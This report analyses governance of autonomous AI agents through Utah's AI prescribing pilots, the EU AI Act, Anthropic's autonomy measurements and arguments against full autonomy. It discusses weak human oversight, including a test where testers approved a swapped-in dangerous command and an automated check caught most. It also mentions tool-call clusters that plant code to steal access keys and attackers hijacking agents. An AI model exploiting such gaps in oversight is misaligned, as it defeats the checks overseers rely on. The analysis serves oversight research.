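*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in early November. The AI's renewals therefore remained at A2 ten months after launch.

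### What 100 or 500 cases can show

Suppose that a pilot records no serious harm at all. If the true rate of serious harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
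| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Nolla Health (2025) advertised that it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad before entering the US. If 0.6% of 50,000 patients were seriously harmed, that would be 300 people. The true rate for acne creams is almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that comes from doctors' long experience with these drugs, and 500 uneventful cases add little to it.

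The 0.6% bound is too low for the AI alone, because a physician approved each of the first 100 prescriptions. A lack of harm among those patients is evidence about the AI and the physician together. Only the next 400 prescriptions test the AI's decisions without prior approval, and counting only those raises the bound to about 0.75%. For the first 100, it is more useful to know how many prescriptions the physicians refused and how much harm those would have caused.

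The cases may not be independent either. For example, a flaw in how the AI grades acne from photographs of dark skin might affect nobody in a sample with few dark-skinned patients, then recur with every dark-skinned patient who applied later. And a physician who reads a prescription the following week sees the AI's decision but not how the patient's skin responded.

Small samples reveal frequent problems more reliably than rare ones. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate probably lies between 89% and 98%, and with 475 of 500 it lies between about 93% and 97%. Either sample is enough to identify an AI that often picks the wrong cream. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a scheme for automated laboratories, also lets a system advance after "typically hundreds" of successful operations, on the grounds that these statistically validate its safety. Hundreds of successes validate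 safety only against failures that would happen about once in a hundred operations or more often.

### Expected gains in access and cost

The case for both pilots is mostly about access. Patients with chronic conditions can run out of medication while they wait for a clinician to renew it, and Nolla is meant to let patients avoid the wait for a dermatologist. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and costs $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but his 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, whom a faster renewal would not help.

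Neither pilot has yet shown such gains. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit after about three months of renewals, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It had only anecdotal reports of advantages such as round-the-clock service, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories. Nolla's two-month-old pilot is too new to judge.

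Savings in physicians' time also have to wait for A3. While a physician checks every renewal, the AI can shorten the work but not remove it. According to the state, Nolla's first stage takes two physicians for a prescription that normally needs one. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue for letting clinical AI act alone on a defined subset of cases, which would leave clinicians more time for the rest. Each extra month at A2 therefore delays the benefit that justified the experiment.

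### Clinicians' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without it patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

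The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI must screen for side effects and interactions at every renewal, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. They declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good defence of the pilot at A2, but the board was concerned about renewals without a physician's judgement, which the agreement allows at A3. For those renewals, the state was relying on safeguards it had not yet tested.

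Pharmacists object more specifically that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug (comment in Drug Topics, 2026). The state's limit on renewals between visits shortens the time a patient could spend on the wrong dose, but it doesn't help the AI detect a wrong dose. Requiring a recent blood-pressure reading before any renewal at A3 would address the objection more directly.

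After three months, Utah had received no reports of serious incidents, and the disagreements between the AI and its reviewers carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But a physician could block any request throughout that period, so these results are little evidence of what would happen without a physician's oversight. An outside security test also found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately.

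Relations have improved since April, and the board now has a working group that reviews pilot proposals with the state. A draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November also moves towards the board's view of oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on a health-technology site, describes the draft law's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before a clinician has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review" by a clinician.

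The draft's definition of meaningful review excludes checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, and approval by a clinician with too little time or information to judge the case. None of the oversight in Nolla's second and third stages would qualify, and a company could not keep a system in the assistive class by having one physician rush through hundreds of prescriptions. Systems without meaningful review could still operate, but only under a temporary agreement like the present ones, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

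Physicians may also have legal reasons to go along with an AI. Nonalgorithmic cites a study in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A physician who expects jurors to react like this may hesitate to overrule the software, which would weaken the independent check that A2 depends on.

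The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, wants AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would make that authority easier to get. It would let states license companies to provide care through AI, including fully autonomous AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, but neither passed.

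## The EU AI Act: sorting systems by use instead of by autonomy

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, assigns a system's risk category mainly by what the system is for. A human approval step has almost no effect on the category, whereas Utah's rules for AI prescribing depend on whether a physician approves each prescription. Under the Act, a tool that only ranks job applicants can therefore face stricter requirements than an agent that pays bills by itself.

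Unlike Singapore's framework, the Act is binding. It sorts AI systems into four categories, with the dates given in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026:

| Category | Example | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use such a system | February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
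| High-risk | Ranking job applicants | Human oversight, accuracy and risk management, among other duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Transparency risk | A customer-service chatbot | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties | – |

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October they had published only one standard. An employer can therefore use an applicant-ranking tool for another year before the high-risk rules apply.

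The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents. These duties depend on a model's capabilities instead of its use.

### Where autonomy appears in the Act

The Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of ...", among other features. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept that wording. But the definition only determines whether the Act applies to a piece of software. The ranking tool and the invoice agent both meet it, and greater autonomy would not move either into a higher category.

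Autonomy matters more for general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models. A model's level of autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it counts as posing systemic risk, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. These duties fall on the model's developer, so they don't limit the permissions that a company gives its own agent.

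The same guidance confirms that agents are not a separate category, because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

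### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is high-risk if its "intended purpose" includes one of the listed uses. The intended purpose is the use the provider, usually the system's developer, describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

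The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain these rules in detail. They are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The draft says human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't avoid the category by promising that a person will check the results.

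A provider can still claim an exemption if a listed system only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepares material for an assessment.

Human involvement can be evidence that the system's task is minor. The provider assesses its own system, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. It can't claim the exemption if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

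### The applicant-ranking tool

Suppose an employer's tool scores CVs against a job description and lists the five best candidates. A recruiter reads the list and decides whom to interview. The tool can't contact anyone or change any records, so it would score low for autonomy and action space on every scale discussed so far.

The CV-scoring system is still high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It doesn't qualify for the exemption, because scoring someone's suitability for a job is itself an evaluation rather than preparation for one, and doing it from a CV is profiling. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which recruiters may override the rankings but still use them as a main input.

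Other recruitment software is classified differently. A system that schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. One that helps candidates improve their CVs is not on the list, because the employer doesn't control it.

The Commission covered recruitment because it is the main way into the labour market and because employers have far more power and information than applicants. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job whether a recruiter or a program sends the rejection.

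### The invoice agent

The invoice agent is not part of a regulated product, and paying suppliers is not a listed use. The closest entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but the agent works out whether the company itself owes money. Checking for forged invoices would not make it high-risk either, because the creditworthiness entry has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

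The agent therefore probably falls outside the high-risk category, although the answer may be less clear when a supplier is a freelancer. Annex III also covers decisions about the terms of people's work, including pay, and the European Commission extends this to self-employed people whose situation resembles an employee's. Paying a freelancer the agreed amount should still fall outside Annex III, because it doesn't alter anyone's rights. But if the company told the agent to choose freelancers for new jobs by their past ratings, the agent would probably become high-risk, even if its tools, payment limit and supervision stayed the same.

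The Act still has some effect on the agent. For example, the transparency rules apply if the agent emails a supplier's staff with questions. But none of the duties the agent triggers concerns the bank connection or the $5,000 limit.

This gap can be defended because the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while the loss from a forged invoice falls mainly on the company that chose to use the agent. The defence is weaker when an agent harms outsiders, for instance by sending one supplier's confidential prices to another.

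### Agents without a fixed purpose

An AI office assistant that can read files, write documents and use a browser has no single purpose. An employee might ask it to compare printers one day and rank job applicants the next.

The provider is responsible for classifying its system, under the supervision of national authorities. According to the European Commission, if the provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs.

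If the provider clearly excludes recruitment and an employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties. Article 25 gives those duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

These rules stop providers from profiting from uses that they officially forbid. They also give providers a strong reason to exclude every listed use, which would leave the duties with customers who may know little about how the system works. An employee could rank the applicants without anyone else at the company knowing that the assistant's purpose had changed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

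Osmond and Jego make two objections to this approach. One is that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes someone else's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act partly addresses this by treating anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name as a provider, even if it is for their own use. A company that builds its own invoice agent is therefore both provider and deployer.

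Their other objection, that a fixed purpose does not suit software that generates its own steps, is harder to answer. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to "get everything ready for Thursday's hiring meeting", and it ranks the candidates without being told to. Ranking candidates is on the high-risk list, but nobody intended the assistant to be used for that.

The draft guidelines are stricter about groups of agents. If one agent converts CVs into a standard format, another scores them and a third invites the highest-scoring candidates to interview, the European Commission treats all three as one high-risk system. The provider can't claim an exemption for the first agent by arguing that it only converts files.

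### The argument for dimensional governance

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories are not enough for systems whose role keeps changing. They propose "dimensional governance", in which organizations and regulators track a system along three dimensions and adjust its oversight as it moves:

- **Decision authority:** whether a person, the system or some combination makes the decisions.
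- **Process autonomy:** how far the system runs without human supervision.
- **Accountability:** how responsibility for the results is divided.

Categories would remain, but as adjustable thresholds on these dimensions. Engin and Hand compare this with lending, where banks score borrowers continuously and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. One threshold for AI is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, at which oversight should shift to statistical audits. Another is the point where a system's advice becomes a decision in practice, which calls for stronger powers to override it. A hospital could detect this shift by measuring how often clinicians reject a diagnostic system's advice.

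Engin and Hand's main example is a system for dispatching ambulances and other emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most of the decisions. As the system takes on more of the work, responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. Engin and Hand argue that static categories can't capture this shift.

The example works poorly against the AI Act because emergency dispatch is on the Annex III list, so the system would be high-risk from the start, even while people still made the decisions. The same is true of their credit-scoring example, in which tools began as decision support and gained real authority as reviewers deferred to them. Human involvement doesn't affect the category, so neither system could leave it as people's role shrank. Their argument is stronger for systems that are not on the list, and for deciding how oversight should change within a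 category.

### The case for fixed categories

A fixed list gives companies legal certainty. A provider can compare its plans with Annex III before it builds anything, and the answer should be the same in every EU country. Under moving thresholds, a tool could become subject to new duties because recruiters had stopped reading CVs carefully. Engin and Hand accept that changing rules too quickly creates uncertainty, and that nobody yet has a standard way to measure a system's position on each dimension.

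The measurement problem also makes enforcement harder. Suppose a law imposed extra duties once recruiters overrode fewer than 5% of a tool's shortlists. If they overrode 3 in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a regulator could not tell whether the tool had crossed the threshold. A larger sample would narrow that range, but an employer could still avoid the duties by having recruiters swap a few names to keep the rate above 5%.

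Checking a system's purpose takes less work than monitoring its autonomy. An authority can request the provider's written assessment, compare it with the sales material and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to start. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but few regulators would have the staff to track every agent in use continuously.

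A list of uses also draws attention to the rights at stake. The ranking tool has little authority or autonomy, and it is clear who is responsible for its use, so someone assessing it on these three dimensions might recommend light oversight. That assessment would not show that the tool could systematically rank women or disabled people lower.

The list is less certain than this case implies. The draft guidance on Annex III is nearly 150 pages long, and many classifications depend on whether a system "materially" influences a decision. Some examples are also hard to reconcile. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, but says that a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data.

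### What each approach would catch

| | Applicant-ranking tool | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories catch | The risk to applicants, from the first use | A change of purpose, such as choosing freelancers |
| Fixed categories miss | Recruiters gradually deferring to the rankings | Removal of the clerk's approval, or a higher payment limit |
| Dimensions catch | Recruiters deferring, if someone measures it | Both of those changes, as increases in authority or autonomy |
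| Dimensions miss | Unfair rankings while recruiters still decide | The difference between an irreversible payment and a harmless action taken equally independently |

Regulators could cover some of these gaps by setting different limits for different uses, which Engin and Hand allow. They also suggest keeping the Act's categories as a baseline and tracking the dimensions within them. This would work well for the ranking tool. Its provider would have the high-risk duties from the start and could tighten oversight if recruiters stopped questioning the results.

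It would do less for the invoice agent, which has no high-risk duties to build on. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can propose new uses, but ordinary company payments do not fit any of the annex's eight areas. Such a law could instead follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which combine a fixed numerical threshold with a power to designate other models based partly on autonomy and tools. For agents, the threshold could be the total that a company lets an agent pay each year without approval, which an inspector could check from bank records.

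## Anthropic's measurements of autonomy and risk in agents people use

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, and most other schemes classify an agent by its design and permissions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how agents that run on its model Claude behave once people are using them. The study doesn't assign agents to levels, but its results can be used to test whether fewer approvals mean less oversight, as several schemes assume.

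### How Claude rated a million tool calls

The study has two sources of data. One is Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from it, each a single request by the model to use a tool. Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's requests into a session, so it analysed each call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came before it.

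The other source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because this is its own product, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when people approved or interrupted the work. But Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

Anthropic's staff could not read the customers' data because of privacy rules, so Claude classified the API calls. For each call, it judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action was irreversible. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent follows explicit instructions, and a high one means it operates independently. Anthropic did not define each score and relied on Claude's general judgement, so the scores are better for comparing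 actions than for measuring any one of them.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent appears to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | API tool calls |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% | API tool calls |
| Action appears irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% | API tool calls |
| Work is software engineering | Nearly 50% | API tool calls |
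| User approves every action automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code sessions |
| User interrupts the agent | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code turns |

The figure of 73% is an upper bound. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Claude may also miss human involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

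People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

### What 0.8% means at scale

At a share of 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. Anthropic reports irreversibility and human involvement separately, so the number of irreversible actions that nobody supervised is unknown. If the two were unrelated, 27% of the 8,000, or 2,160, would have had no person involved. The number would be lower if customers reserved human approval for irreversible actions, as Singapore's framework suggests.

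A particular agent's share of irreversible actions can also be far from the average. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times before it releases anything, and each edit counts as a separate call. The invoice agent can handle a simple bill in three calls, the last of which is the payment. If the payment is irreversible, a third of the agent's actions on that bill are irreversible, which is more than 40 times the average.

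Small classification errors can also distort the counts of rare categories. If Claude mislabelled just 0.5% of the reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 actions labelled irreversible would actually be reversible. Claude could have missed some irreversible actions too, because reversibility depends on the setting, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they reopened browser tabs.

### The high-risk, high-autonomy corner

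Anthropic grouped similar tool calls into clusters and plotted each cluster's average risk against its average autonomy. Most clusters are low in risk, while their autonomy varies widely. These examples come from the extremes:

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
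| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few clusters are high in both risk and autonomy, the combination that Safin and Balta consider hardest to justify. That combination was evidently uncommon among the main uses of Claude's API in early 2026.

The plot shows only each cluster's average, so it can't show that dangerous autonomous actions were rare within a cluster. A cluster of 98 calls with a risk of 2 and two calls with a risk of 10 averages only 2.16. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use tried by only a handful of companies would not appear.

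Other problems could make the corner look fuller than it is. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

Whether the corner is empty also depends on how Claude scores risk. Claude gave cryptocurrency trading an average risk score of 2.2, close to the 1.7 it gave sending meeting reminders. Hsu and colleagues rank moving funds among the most serious types of action, so an assessor who followed their ranking might place the trading cluster in the corner.

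### How long agents work without stopping

In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

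The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work, and not only from better models. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Turn lengths alone are weak evidence for this, because many tasks are small and a faster model finishes the same task in a shorter turn.

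A long turn may also include a lot of waiting. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes in telemetry from companies that use Claude Code. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

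### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users have little need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

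This explanation is plausible, but the data compare different people. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start or taken on harder tasks. Users also interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. In 32% of cases they were correcting it or supplying missing technical context, and in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

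The results are still evidence against using approvals to measure oversight. Narayanan and Nagaraj's autonomy scale, for example, has no score for a user who approves nothing in advance but watches the screen and interrupts. The five user roles describe this case better, because a user who can pause and redirect the agent has more control than an observer who can only switch it off. INSYTE would also capture the difference, because it rates intervention and oversight separately.

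Watching an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand when those actions can't be undone. A programmer can interrupt an agent after a bad edit and restore the file, but a clerk who interrupts the invoice agent after it makes a payment is too late to stop the payment.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a follow-up from June 2026, measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who approves every command automatically may therefore still be directing the work. Prompts from experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, so a long chain of actions taken without approval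 can be a sign that the user knows the task well.

Agents also limit their own autonomy by asking questions. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found instead that users interrupted more often, in 3.5–5.2% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3%. Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. The studies may disagree because their users or definitions differed, but the disagreement makes an agent's questions an uncertain safeguard.

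### How carefully people review requests

Asking users for permission is only useful if they refuse dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with automation bias.

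An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), and people caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring a person's approval as well would therefore have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, which it calls auto mode. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and an engineer protecting a real database might be more careful. The result is still a serious problem for schemes that give full credit for a human checkpoint. If a clerk had to review every payment and caught forged invoices at the testers' rate, the review would prevent less than a seventh of the losses. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula reduces the invoice agent's risk score by more than 60% when this review is added.

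People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may simply need more changes, but the difference supports asking for approval rarely and only when the decision matters, since people may examine requests more closely when they get fewer of them.

### One company's customers, rated by its own model

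The February figures describe only Claude's users, and agents built on other models may have different safeguards and uses. The figures are also old, because Anthropic has since released more capable models and, in August, made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The earlier rates of automatic approval come from a product that asked for permission by default, so they are a poor guide to current use.

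Another problem is that Claude rates its own use. It could misjudge the risk of its actions in the same way it does while working, and nobody can read the customers' data to check. Later work showed that this kind of automated analysis can mislead. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, and some questions that had worked on public conversations produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

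One of the groups, from Stanford, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affected others or were hard to undo, in over half of conversations. This is compatible with the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, because a conversation about a legal dispute may be consequential even if every tool call in it only reads a document. A low share of irreversible actions is therefore not evidence that little is at stake.

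### Data from other developers

The closest equivalent is OpenAI's study of Codex, its coding and office agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents ran and how many each person used at once. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

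In the week before, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time, and Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. The number of agents matters for oversight because someone correcting one agent is probably not watching the other four. The length of a single turn doesn't measure how many agents a person is running. The Codex study has no ratings of risk or reversibility to compare with Anthropic's.

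Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, looked across developers by studying 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that can change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development tools made up 90% of downloads, so the concentration in programming is not limited to Anthropic's customers.

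A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and many changes, such as editing a file, are easy to reverse. But Stein's classifications are easier to check than Anthropic's. Although Claude made both, the descriptions of the tools Stein studied are public, and 14 human reviewers agreed with 81% of Claude's judgements about whether these tools read, analyse or act.

### What developers disclose about their agents

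Few developers have published usage data like this, so a company choosing an agent usually has to rely on its documentation. For the latest AI Agent Index, the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues not only rated the autonomy of 30 agents but also looked for eight types of public safety information about each one:

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
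|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | L1–L2 during setup, often L3–L5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The types of agent that can run with the least supervision therefore have the least published safety information. Autonomy may not be the reason, since the large AI companies publish the most and several of their products are in the chat group.

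Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document that reports a developer's safety tests: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of most others published nothing comparable or described only the underlying model, which leaves out risks from the agent's tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

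Basic controls were better documented. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act autonomously had none. Some browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as payments, while Perplexity's Comet carried on without approval once a user started it.

Missing documentation doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company that buys an agent without this information can collect some of it in a trial by logging how many actions are irreversible, how often staff refuse a request and how many planted errors they catch.

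## Productivity gains against harm: the evidence and the arithmetic

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue that the risks of the most autonomous agents outweigh their benefits and that nobody should build them. The paper describes what agents could improve and damage but quantifies neither. Trials, surveys and incident reports now provide some figures, though fewer than a deployer needs.

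### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. The examples here are variations on the invoice agent:

| Level | What the model controls | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes an invoice for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sends an invoice to "pay" or "query" |
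| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what input | Chooses the search that looks up an order |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The invoice agent as it stands |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to connect to a new bank |

They then collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and drew fourteen values from them. For each value, they consider how an agent could help or harm, and what changes as people give up control. Six of the fourteen show the range:

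| Value | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Useful work when the agent is right | One error leads to others | More risk |
| Assistiveness | More help with less guidance | Job losses and over-reliance | More of both |
| Efficiency | People finish more tasks | Finding and fixing errors takes time | More of both |
| Flexibility | Works with many systems | Can drain a bank account it is connected to | More risk |
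| Privacy | Fewer people see a confidential task | Exposes contacts, calendars and messages | More risk |
| Safety | Robots take over dangerous work | Harmless steps combine into a harmful result | More risk |

They say more autonomy could also bring more benefit for five values: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and, some people argue, sustainability. Safety worries them most, because a failure can kill someone or lead to further harms. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and steals confidential files can use those files to find the next victim. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, with reliable ways for people to override them and tests to check that the agents stay within their limits.

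The conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports. The paper's appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of full autonomy, so "no clear benefit" has to mean that the harms outweigh this benefit, but the paper measures neither. Some of the increase in risk also comes from how the appendix describes the top level, where the agent acts on fictions that nobody can verify or correct. Any agent that did this would be dangerous, but an agent can write its own code without acting on such fictions.

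Their historical example is more persuasive. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews ran to their stations. Staff discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports the case for independent evidence as much as the case for human control, since an officer who could see only the faulty display would have had nothing to compare it with. A clerk who approves a payment after reading only the agent's summary of the invoice also has nothing to check the summary against.

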